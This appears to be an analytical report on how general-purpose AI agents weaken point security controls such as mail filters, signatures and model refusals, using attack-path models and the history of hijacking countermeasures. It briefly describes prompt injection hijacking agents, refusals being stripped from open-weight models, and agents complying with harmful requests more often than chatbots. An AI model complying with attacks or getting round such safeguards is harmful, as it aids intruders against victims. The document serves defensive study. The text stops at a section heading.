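# Why single-stage security controls weaken against adversaries who direct general-purpose AI agents

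## Attack stages, point mitigations and the adversary with an agent

Computer security controls are measures meant to stop, slow or reveal an attack. Most are point mitigations, which act at one stage of an attack or against one technique. For example, a mail filter examines incoming messages, antivirus software looks for known malicious files, and a patch closes one flaw in one program. A point mitigation works as long as the adversary has no easy way around it. General-purpose agents are AI systems that plan and carry out many kinds of task with software tools once someone has given them a goal in ordinary language. They may give adversaries an easy way around point mitigations.

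The testable claim is that a point mitigation loses value as the adversary's repertoire widens and switching costs fall. A path is one complete sequence of stages that would reach the adversary's goal. The repertoire is the set of paths that a particular adversary can carry out, which may be much smaller than the set that exists. Switching cost is the time, money and learning needed to move from a blocked path to another. A thief of payroll records might know only how to write convincing emails, in which case a good mail filter ends the campaign. A thief who could also use a stolen password, or break in through an unpatched web server, would be delayed only by an afternoon. The filter is worth far less against the second thief, even though it catches the same emails.

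Evidence could weaken the claim by showing that adversaries with agents give up when blocked about as often as people did before, or that the extra paths don't work in practice. The claim also doesn't apply to a chokepoint, a stage that every feasible path must pass through, because having more paths doesn't help the adversary avoid it.

### The attack as a chain

Stage-by-stage defence owes much to Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin's *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, whose incident response team faced patient, well-funded intruders. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and divided an intrusion into seven stages. Later writers also call this the cyberattack chain.

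| Stage | What the adversary does | A control at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and studies targets | Analysis of visits to the website |
| Weaponization | Packs malicious code into a deliverable file | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, by email for example | Mail or web filter, alert staff |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code, usually through a software flaw | Patch |
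| Installation | Leaves a backdoor for later access | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Opens a channel from the victim's machine to the adversary's server | Firewall rule |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | Audit log, decoy system |

The controls come from a grid by Hutchins and colleagues that lists the attack stages down one side and a defender's possible actions (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy) along the other. A security manager can use the empty cells to decide where to spend money next. Hutchins and colleagues also wrote that "just one mitigation breaks the chain", because the adversary has to get through every stage.

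A chain in this sense describes a single attempt, but these intruders made many. Hutchins and colleagues were optimistic about the whole series because they assumed that an adversary must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions affordable. Their case study from March 2009 shows how much their optimism depends on this assumption. On 3 and 4 March an intruder sent Lockheed Martin staff emails whose attachments exploited a flaw in Adobe's PDF reader. On 23 March the same intruder returned with a new sender address, new recipients and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft and the defenders, so no signature for it could have existed. But the intruder had kept the old backdoor and installer and sent the mail through the same network address as on 4 March, which was enough for the defenders to recognise and stop the attack.

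The defence's success therefore depended on what the adversary left unchanged. Hutchins and colleagues note that a different backdoor and installer would have been enough to evade a team that watches only what happens after a machine is compromised. They proposed putting controls at every stage so that the adversary would have to change everything at once, which they assumed would take too much effort. Their paper supports using many blocks, although people sometimes cite the kill chain in favour of a single well-placed one.

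### The catalogue of techniques

The chain has a delivery stage but lists few of the ways to deliver anything. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, began listing them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue of the same name to exercises in which some MITRE staff imitated known intruders on a closely monitored part of its network while others tried to detect them. Both sides needed a shared list of what real adversaries do. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

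A tactic is the reason for an action, such as keeping access to a machine after it restarts. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as scheduling a task that runs later. Sub-techniques are more specific forms of techniques, and a procedure is how a particular adversary carried one out. MITRE's *Updates – October 2026* lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 types of mitigation for the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks and cloud services. According to MITRE's *Updates – April 2026*, that release split one of the 14 tactics counted in older studies into two. Some of the growth since 2015 came from widening the scope beyond the first version, which dealt mainly with Windows. Still, each tactic has about fifteen listed techniques on average, and an adversary who fails with one can, in principle, try the others.

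Organisations came to use ATT&CK as a planning tool. They mark which techniques their controls address, look for gaps and compare products on the result. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 57% of security professionals used the catalogue to judge how well their products worked. The paper also examines the detection rules of three commercial products. Each product had rules for 48% to 55% of the techniques. Excluding rules that the vendors rated low or medium risk reduced this to about a quarter. Of the 191 techniques then listed, 53 had no rule in any of the three products. Some of those techniques take place outside what these products monitor, such as on social media, and for others any rule would raise too many false alarms.

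Even a technique marked as covered may still be open to attack. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) counts the behaviourally distinct ways of carrying out a technique, which she calls implementations. If the rules detect two of a technique's eight implementations, the usual colour-coded chart will still show the technique in green. Strom and colleagues had warned against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, partly because nobody can know every procedure in advance. Partial coverage could still work well against intruders who stuck to one practised routine, provided the defender knew that routine. It works less well against an adversary who can try the other implementations.

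### Three everyday examples

A phishing filter works at the delivery stage of an attack. It checks for messages that impersonate someone or carry a dangerous link or attachment, and it does not stop an adversary who gets in another way.

A malware signature matches some fixed feature of a known malicious file, often its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. An adversary can evade a hash signature with almost no effort, because any change to the file changes the hash. David Bianco, a security architect, ranked the clues that defenders use by how much trouble losing each one causes the adversary, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* describes hashes as easy to change, and tactics, techniques and procedures as "sticky and expensive". *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) turned the idea into a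 method for writing better detection rules, which is to find the signals that appear however an adversary carries out a given technique, then narrow them down to cut false alarms. A rule built this way still works when the adversary changes tools, but fails when the adversary switches to another technique with the same purpose. The defender's protection against that switch is the effort it takes to learn the other technique.

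Refusal by a model is the newest of the three and is a safeguard, meaning a control that an AI provider places on its own model or service. A refusal withholds the model's help with an attack, but the person asking may be able to do the work unaided or get help elsewhere. Refusal also seems to be weaker in agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which agents complied with harmful requests more often than the same underlying models did as chatbots.

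### What changes for the person directing an agent

Attack software has automated single stages for decades. The intruders who targeted Lockheed Martin, for example, already had programs that packed malicious code into documents. A general-purpose agent has a broader range, since the same system can research a target, draft a message, write a script, read the resulting error and decide how to respond. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* similarly describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that do a wide range of tasks in different contexts.

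An adversary who directs an agent therefore no longer has to learn or hire skills one at a time. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) call this the cost collapse argument in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Finding unknown flaws, writing code to exploit them and deceiving people convincingly have demanded time and expertise, which kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. Their main worry about advanced AI is that it makes those stages much faster and less dependent on expertise. By June 2026 there was some sign of this in practice. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and concluded that working across the entire attack chain no longer required top technical skill. Underground marketplaces also sell pre-packaged AI tools,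 according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, so some adversaries don't need to assemble the system themselves.

An agent can also begin a different attempt as soon as one fails, and can do so against many targets at once. Lockheed Martin's intruder in 2009 took nineteen days to return with a new exploit, and Hutchins and colleagues assumed that a person with "hands on the keyboard" would run the later stages. The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that probing thousands of targets, and adapting to each, adds almost no cost, and that an agent can be an effective attacker without being an expert hacker. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that even GPT-4, a model from 2023, could exploit already published flaws for a few dollars each.

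None of this requires agents to invent anything. Each adversary's repertoire can grow towards the full catalogue of techniques while the catalogue stays the same size. Every action that Guru and colleagues recorded fitted a category already in ATT&CK, but they found no entries for an agent linking the stages together by itself or changing course during an operation. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) had made a similar complaint a year earlier in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, writing that the established frameworks "were not designed to account for attackers using AI". MITRE has since added AI-enabled techniques, in its October 2026 release, but a list of techniques is poorly suited to recording how quickly an attacker moves between them.

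Defenders can use agents too, which is probably the best reason to doubt that the balance shifts towards attackers overall. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) argues that both sides benefit from easier planning and adaptation and from depending less on scarce experts. Hutchins and colleagues had already written that the defender's advantage depends on introducing countermeasures faster than adversaries evolve. The claim about point mitigations concerns only the value of a given control while it remains unchanged, and some controls change slowly. Microsoft, for example, patched the PowerPoint flaw fifty days after the attack that revealed it. Agents may well shorten such delays, but defenders would then rely more on replacing controls quickly than on any one control.

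### Three positions an adversary can occupy

Where the agent runs and who owns it determine which controls can reach an adversary. In the cases that follow, a person with malicious intent directs the agent. Agents that misbehave without such direction are a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separates malicious use from malfunctions and loss of control.

Some adversaries run an agent on their own machines using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. No provider sees the requests or can close the account, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that attackers can easily remove the trained-in refusals from a model they possess. The remaining defenses are the target's own controls, from mail filters to audit logs, and any earlier restrictions on the release of models or the supply of computing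 power. These adversaries do have to use a somewhat weaker model. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models matched the best models released four to five months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in its 2025 tests. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in frontier capability.

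Other adversaries misuse a provider's service, as the attackers did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. They face the provider's safeguards as well as the target's controls. Guru and colleagues describe several of these safeguards: blocking prohibited requests as they arrive, banning accounts, and a verification programme for work that both attackers and defenders do. A refusal applies to a single request, whereas account monitoring can cover a whole sequence, so it may recognise an attack whose separate steps look ordinary, at least if the adversary keeps to one account. That recognition may still come late. After the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, which ATT&CK now lists, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but VentureBeat reported that taxpayers' records were already in unknown hands.

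An adversary may instead hijack an agent that belongs to someone else, usually through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it. *Agentic AI Security* distinguishes this from agents that carry out attacks themselves, because here an outsider manipulates a model whose owner intends no harm. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths these systems open up. Banning the adversary's account achieves little, since the adversary may not have one. The provider can train the model to resist planted instructions. The agent's owner can screen what it reads, require a person's approval for risky actions, and limit its authority,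 for example with security capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each grant a specific right to use one resource. Ordinary detection is harder because a hijacked agent works with valid permissions, and Strom and colleagues noted that the use of a valid account rarely justifies an alarm by itself. Those permissions also limit what the adversary can do through the agent, so the owner can reduce the adversary's repertoire by narrowing them.

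Adversaries can also move between these positions. Criminologists use the term displacement when offenders respond to a control by changing place or method. This report uses the broader term substitution for a change of path, technique, target or tool. Someone who loses an account with one provider can switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model a few months behind. A safeguard on a single company's service is therefore also a point mitigation, and much of its value depends on how well the next-best model would do the same task.

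## What models of attack paths predict about a single control

The value of any single control, such as a provider's refusals, depends on what the adversary would do instead. Since the 1990s, researchers have modeled these alternatives as trees or networks, assigned a cost to each step, and calculated how much a control raises the cost of the whole attack.

### Attack trees and attack graphs

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the adversary's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of achieving it underneath. In its main example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging a faulty installation beforehand. Any one of these is enough, so an OR node joins them. An AND node joins steps that are all required, such as listening in on the owner and getting the owner to say the combination.

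Once every step has a cost, an analyst can work out the cost of the goal from the bottom up. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. The analyst can also record other facts about each step, such as whether it is legal or needs special equipment, and then cross out whatever a particular adversary can't or won't do. Schneier thought, for example, that bored graduate students would not usually resort to bribery or blackmail. The remaining branches are that adversary's repertoire.

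Attack trees also let a defender estimate the effect of a control before adopting it. For a thief without special equipment, the cheapest way into the safe is to bribe the person who knows the combination, at $20,000. Schneier supposes that the owner raises this person's pay, so that a bribe now costs $80,000. This adds only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe, because the thief can presumably hire thugs to threaten the same person for $60,000. Schneier similarly argues that longer encryption keys do little for users of PGP, an email encryption program, because spying on the recipient's computer is much easier than breaking the encryption.

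Routes through a computer network split and rejoin, which is awkward to draw as a tree, so analysts often use an attack graph. Its nodes are things the adversary might control, such as an account or a machine, and its edges are possible moves between them. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, cite a survey of over 180 attack graphs and trees that found more than 90 definitions. The kind they consider most useful to practitioners describes Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in company networks. In these graphs, an edge from one account or machine to another means that whoever controls the first can take over the second, often through a permission that somebody granted for ordinary reasons.

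These graphs can have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges, according to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026). Ngo cites a report that about 70% of users in the networks surveyed had at least one path to the most privileged accounts and resources. A scan of a large company typically finds thousands of weaknesses, far more than its administrators can fix, so they commonly score each one for severity and start with the most severe. Ngo objects that such scores ignore how weaknesses combine into paths.

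The mathematics for choosing what to block came from operations research. In *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, Israeli and Wood (2002) study a contest in which one side has a limited budget for destroying or lengthening links in a network, and the other side then takes the shortest remaining route. The blocker wants that route to be as long as possible. In their paper the blocker is attacking someone else's network, whereas in computer security the blocker is the defender, but the problem has the same form. Length stands for whatever the adversary wants to minimize, such as money, time or risk.

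### What one control adds

Suppose that the adversary's cheapest path costs C and runs through stage s, and that the cheapest path avoiding s costs C′. The defender places a control at s that adds d to the cost of getting through. Every path through s now costs d more, so the cheapest of them costs C + d. Paths that avoid s cost the same as before. The adversary takes the cheaper option and pays min(C + d, C′). Without the control the adversary would have paid C, so the control has raised the adversary's cost by

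min(d, C′ − C).

The control therefore adds the smaller of its own strength, d, and the gap to the next-best path. In the example of the safe, d is $60,000 and the gap is $40,000, so the last $20,000 of the bribe's extra cost adds no protection. If another path that avoids s is just as cheap, the gap is zero and the control adds nothing.

Researchers outside security have also studied the gap C′ − C. In *Vickrey Prices and Shortest Paths*, Hershberger and Suri define a link's worth to someone sending data by the shortest route as the length of the shortest path without the link minus the length with it. For a defender, this difference is the most that even the strongest control on that link can gain.

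A made-up example shows how the gap changes when switching paths takes less effort. Path A takes an adversary 10 units of effort. Path B takes 12, plus 18 to learn because the adversary has never used it, for a total of 30. The defender has a control that adds 15. An agent then cuts the effort of learning path B from 18 to 1.

| Situation | Path A | Path B | Adversary pays | Gain from the control |
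|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, no control | 10 | 30 | 10 | – |
| No agent, control on A only | 25 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Agent, no control | 10 | 13 | 10 | – |
| Agent, control on A only | 25 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Agent, control at a stage that A and B share | 25 | 28 | 25 | 15 |

The control on path A is as hard to overcome as before, so testing it alone would give the same result in both cases. But its value has fallen by four-fifths because the adversary no longer needs to overcome it. The same control would keep its full value at a stage that both paths share.

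An adversary spends the 18 units of learning only once, so the effect of the control also depends on the number of attacks. Without an agent, ten attacks would take 250 units if the adversary forced path A each time, or 138 if they learned path B and used that. Ten attacks on an unprotected path A would have taken 100, so the control adds 38 in total, or just under 4 per attack. The agent lowers this to about 2. Easier learning therefore makes the most difference for people who attack once or rarely, because professionals who could spread the learning over many victims already had a fairly easy way around the control.

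The last row of the table depends on path B sharing a stage with path A. In the same symbols, s is a chokepoint when C ≤ W < C′, where W is the most that the adversary can or will spend. This means that at least one path through s is within that limit and every path around s exceeds it. A control at s stops the attack if C + d > W.

A stage can be a chokepoint for one adversary and not for another. Without the agent, an adversary with 22 units can't take path B, which requires 30, so every stage on path A is a chokepoint and a control that adds 15 units there stops the attack. With the agent, path B requires only 13 units and the attack goes ahead. Some chokepoints are safer because no other path exists, and easier learning can't create one. A defender who relies on a chokepoint needs to know whether the other paths are impossible or just too difficult for the adversary at present.

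Even at a true chokepoint, though, the control keeps its value only while d stays the same, and d falls if the agent also makes the control easier to overcome.

Agents could also make a single control more valuable by making only the paths that run through it easier. Suppose that path B takes 13 units of effort, including 1 to learn it, and that a further advance cuts path A from 10 units to 4. The control on path A then adds 9 units to the attack instead of 3. This might happen to mail filters if agents improved much more at writing deceptive messages than at anything else. Removing the control would be more dangerous after the advance, but the defender who keeps it is no safer than before, since the adversary still needs 13 units.

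### Blocking several paths at once

A defender who can't find a chokepoint has to block several stages together. In *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes*, Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber define the k most vital arcs of a network as the k links whose removal lengthens the shortest path the most. When k is 1, a computer can find that link by trying each link on the shortest path in turn. For larger k, they prove that the problem is NP-hard even if all links have the same length, so no known method is fast on every large network.

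Repeatedly blocking whichever single link helps most can protect a network much less than choosing the links together. Guo and colleagues give a small example. Three entry accounts all lead to one machine, and two equally long routes lead from there to the target. The adversary starts at one of the three accounts at random, and the defender can block two links. Blocking only one of the final routes achieves nothing, because the adversary takes the other, so a defender who chooses one link at a time blocks two of the entry accounts instead. If each move succeeds 95% of the time, the adversary still reaches the target in about 29% of cases. Blocking both final routes would have reduced this to zero.

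A list of point mitigations can fail in this way even when the defender has judged each one correctly, because a control that is useless alone may be necessary as part of a set. Guo and colleagues show that the shortcut finds the best defence when the graph is exactly a tree, in which each node has only one way forward. It works poorly when an attacker can substitute one path for another, and a general-purpose agent makes more paths usable.

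*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) identifies the best fixed defence for a single valuable target. The defender spends the whole budget on the easiest cut to defend, where a cut is a set of edges that separates the adversary's starting point from the target. Within that cut, edges that are harder to defend get more of the budget, so that every edge costs the adversary the same to cross. A firewall around a company network follows this logic, because the perimeter is much smaller than the interior.

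In this model, an undefended edge costs the adversary nothing to cross, so a defender who leaves out one edge of the only cut gains nothing from defending the others. A wider repertoire also lowers the adversary's cost when the defender covers every edge. With a budget of 30 and a cut of three equally difficult edges, the adversary's cost is 10. If an agent opens up three more such edges and no smaller cut exists elsewhere, that cost falls to 5.

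### The weakest link, and the case for waiting

Economists reached similar conclusions by asking who has an incentive to take care. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes three ways people's efforts can combine, using city walls as examples. Under total effort, a wall's strength depends on the sum of its builders' work. Under weakest link, the city's safety depends on the lowest point of the wall. Under best shot, the city has several walls, and its safety depends only on the highest.

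An attack tree mixes these rules. The steps on one path behave like total effort, since the adversary must put effort into all of them, while the choice between paths follows the weakest-link rule. Varian finds that a weakest-link system is only as reliable as its least motivated contributor makes it. Adding contributors who differ in how burdensome they find care makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome. Extra paths in an adversary's repertoire have much the same effect, because any of them might be poorly defended.

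Varian also adds an adversary who works against the defender, and here small changes can have abrupt results. Each side has a ratio of the cost of effort to the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. An agent that slightly lowers the cost of the attacker's effort could therefore shift the outcome from the first case to the second, provided the two ratios were close to begin with. An agent that lowers the cost of the defender's effort has the opposite effect. The result depends on the simple assumption that only the difference between the two efforts matters.

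Defenders often don't know which link is weakest, which may be a reason to wait and see before adding some defences. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models this problem with a defender who faces 25 possible threats. The defender knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of what each attack costs, while the adversary knows the true costs. In every round, the defender chooses which threats to block, and the adversary uses the cheapest remaining attack if it is profitable. The asset is worth $1 million, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The paper compares a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add them later.

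| Uncertainty about attack costs | Everything decided at the start: defences | Rounds with an attack | Defences can follow later: defences at the start | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks than one who gets only one chance to buy, but earns a return of 52.8% on security spending instead of 31.2%, because less of the money goes on defences against threats that never appear. With high uncertainty, the defender with only one chance buys nothing. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are side effects of sensible spending. Their motivating example is payment card fraud in Britain, which moved elsewhere after banks introduced chips and PINs.

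This case for waiting depends on the defender losing little in discovering each weak link. In the model, the adversary attacks once per round, the loss is 2.5% of the asset's value, and the defender can close the link before the next round. If the repair takes a week and an agent repeats the attack every day, the defender loses $175,000 before the link is closed. The adversary might also try the next link within hours of the repair, which would bring the next loss forward but wouldn't add to the number of weak links the defender has to discover.

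Switching between attack paths is by itself less of a problem than slow repair. Barth and colleagues compare a defender who starts with no knowledge of the system and keeps moving money towards the edges that adversaries have attacked with one who knows the whole system in advance but must settle on a single allocation. The adversary sees the current defences in every round and can switch to any path freely. Over many rounds, the adversary's average profit against the first defender still falls to about what it would be against the best fixed defence.

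The number of edges has little effect on this result. The upper limit on the learning defender's disadvantage shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of edges. A system with 10,000 edges instead of 100 would need about twice as many rounds to reach the same limit. This is encouraging for defenders who worry that agents will find more paths. But a round ends when the defender has seen the attack and reallocated the budget, so a defender who is attacked a hundred times before reacting can adjust only once in response to a hundred losses.

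Barth and colleagues set two conditions: no single attack can be catastrophic, and the defender must be able to move the budget without penalty. Waiting can therefore make sense for a shop that loses a little to each fraud and can change its checks overnight. It is a poor plan for a hospital, which can't make patients' records private again once somebody has published them. Böhme and Moore add that, when uncertainty is moderate, there is more reason to buy extra defences at the start if the money spent on them can't be recovered. They also note that their model counts only the defender's own losses. A company may find it profitable to leave a weakness open even if criminals use its machines to attack other people.

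Agents probably also make attack costs harder to estimate. In the table, a defender who is more uncertain postpones more of the spending, so agents may encourage waiting while making it more expensive.

### Layers and repeated tries

The usual answer to weak controls is to use several of them. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attempts. If their failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If every attempt that gets past one layer also gets past the others, 1 in 10 succeeds and two of the layers add nothing. This resembles Varian's best-shot case, in which extra walls don't help. At the other extreme, three layers that never fail on the same attempt would stop everything. Testing each layer alone would give a 90% success rate in all three cases.

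Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let many more attempts through. Suppose that none of three layers can recognise 1% of attempts, all of one type, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer can still stop 90% of attempts overall, but about 1 in 93 now gets past all three, roughly eleven times as many as under full independence. An adversary who discovers which type gets through will send only that type, and the layers will then stop nothing, because the 90% average holds only for the original mixture of attempts and the adversary controls that mixture.

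Repeated attempts also raise the adversary's chance of success. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, a hundred attempts give about a 9.5% chance of at least one success. The chance passes one half at 693 attempts and reaches 63% at a thousand. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Sending the same file to the same scanner a hundred times will normally produce the same answer each time, so the adversary has to change something that affects whether the layers stop the attempt. An agent that can easily vary its approach comes closer to these figures than a human team, which may run out of variations or patience early. The same arithmetic applies to the refusals, filters and account monitoring that AI providers stack on their services.

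The people who run the layers can make the layers' failures less independent. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because of free riding, where each person leaves the work to others. Two employees who both approve a payment may each check it less carefully than one who knows nobody else will. An organisation that adds a layer therefore has to consider whether the existing layers will still work as well.

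Layering also does nothing to protect other paths. Three layers on path A multiply its difficulty, but the difference in difficulty between paths A and B still limits what the defender gains. A better reason to defend several stages, given by Barth and colleagues, is that the adversary may want what lies along the way. In their example, a web server holds something of modest value and leads to a more valuable database. Splitting the budget evenly limits the adversary to one unit of reward per unit of cost. If the whole budget goes to the web server, the adversary earns five units by going through to the database. If it all goes to the database, the adversary can take what the web server holds at no cost.

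### Detection and missing paths

So far, a failed attempt has only wasted the adversary's effort. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a model in which each move can succeed, fail or lead to detection. The adversary can look for another way after a failure, but detection ends the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding and a 1 in 100 chance of being detected. The adversary's chance of ever succeeding is then 1 in 11, about 9%, however many attempts or paths are available. Without detection, that chance would approach 100% as the number of attempts grew.

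A control that reveals the adversary can thus be worth more than min(d, C′ − C), because it also takes away the paths that the adversary hasn't tried yet. How much more depends largely on whether detection ends the attack. An adversary who can come back from a new account or machine has spent some effort but kept most of the repertoire. Ngo studies decoys for cases in which administrators can't remove an edge because people need it for their work. In one of his models, the aim is to maximize the time between the first decoy alarm and the loss of the most privileged account. A faster adversary would shorten that time even if the decoys worked perfectly.

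All these calculations also need a reasonably complete list of paths. Schneier advised people to show their tree to someone else and revise it over several months, and still warned that they might have forgotten an attack. Missing a path tends to make existing controls look more effective than they are. If the missing path avoids stage s and is cheaper than the known alternatives, the true C′ is lower than the defender believes, and the control at s is worth less. Maps also go out of date. Ngo points out that permissions and sign-ins constantly change an Active Directory graph, while most methods use a single snapshot.

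The effort an attack path requires is harder to map than its connections. A network scan can reveal that path B exists, but the 18 units of effort an adversary would need to learn it depend on that adversary's skills, tools and patience. Defenders can only estimate that effort from what adversaries do when something blocks their usual path.

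## What happened when single controls met human adversaries

Governments, police forces and companies have often blocked one kind of attack and then measured what happened to the others. The cases here all predate AI agents, so they show how much attackers switch to other kinds of attack when they have to do the work themselves.

### Metal detectors and fortified embassies

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that hijackings worldwide had averaged more than 16 a quarter until then, and immediately fell by almost eleven a quarter. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) cites an estimate by the economist William Landes, who studied mainly US aircraft. He estimated that without mandatory screening,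 and with hijackers facing the same odds of arrest as in 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, compared with the eleven that took place.

By that measure the control was a great success. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, combined two statistical methods to study what happened to other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. A vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters, so a wave of kidnappings can change the forecast for hijackings. Intervention analysis adds a variable that is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards, and estimates how much the number of each kind of attack changed when the policy began.

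They found that the detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations increased. Sandler reports 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft, and 7 more assassinations.

The United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, with a similar result. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, according to Sandler, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the protected compounds increased. In both cases the new attacks could be worse than the old ones. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) notes that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings.

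*Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Bocchino's University of Alabama article about Enders's work, goes further, describing the substitution as one for one and adding that the detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents. The estimates above don't quite fit this, since they imply about 19 extra attacks for 14 hijackings prevented. The yearly totals in Sandler's paper fit better, averaging 377 incidents in 1970–1972 and 374 in 1973–1975. But the totals in the first three years ranged from 264 to 558, so a real change of fifty incidents a year could easily go unnoticed.

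Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found seven evaluations with at least a moderately strong design. The results on airport security averaged 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The average across all these results was a reduction of about 1, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 2.9 to an increase of 1.0).

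The closeness of 6.3 and 6.8 is weaker evidence for one-for-one substitution than it appears. The figure of 6.8 is an average over several outcomes, including bombings, hostage-taking and attacks that wounded people, some of which overlap, so subtracting it from 6.3 doesn't give the change in the total. Lum and colleagues call their pooled figures illustrative, partly because the results were not independent of one another. Five of the seven studies also drew on versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents, and Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of them. The review therefore supports substitution after 1973 but doesn't show how complete it was.

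Lum and colleagues found that fortifying embassies had no significant effect. Their average combined attacks that fortification should reduce with attacks that it might increase, so substitution would also produce an average near zero. But they looked for a pattern by type of attack and found none, so the evidence for substitution at embassies comes mainly from Enders and Sandler's own estimates.

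The people who stopped hijacking aircraft may also have been different from those who took up kidnapping. Dugan and colleagues studied 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003, with especially complete information on 828 of them. They found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely, but the policies they examined significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings. Many hijackers in those years wanted to go to Cuba. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that the terrorism data include flights diverted there for political reasons such as asylum. Someone seeking asylum gains nothing by kidnapping a diplomat. Six weeks after screening began, in February 1973, the United States and Cuba also agreed to extradite or punish hijackers, so quarterly data can't separate the effects of the two measures.

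Some of the decline therefore probably came from deterring people who had no other path, and some of the rise in kidnapping may have had other causes. Incident counts can't show whether any particular group switched. Still, anyone who judges a control only by the attack it blocks will overlook any substitution that did occur. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, calls airport screening "Promising" because hijackings fell, although its summary also mentions the rise in other attacks.

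The detectors also became less effective. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that hijackings returned between 1978 and 1981, after attackers found weapons that the machines did not detect. Sandler adds that news reports let other groups copy such innovations quickly, so only one group had to invent each one. An adversary could thus avoid the airport altogether or, some years later, get through the control more easily. The value of a control depends on how hard it is to avoid and how hard it is to get through, as the models of attack paths predict.

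### Ordinary crime moves less than people expect

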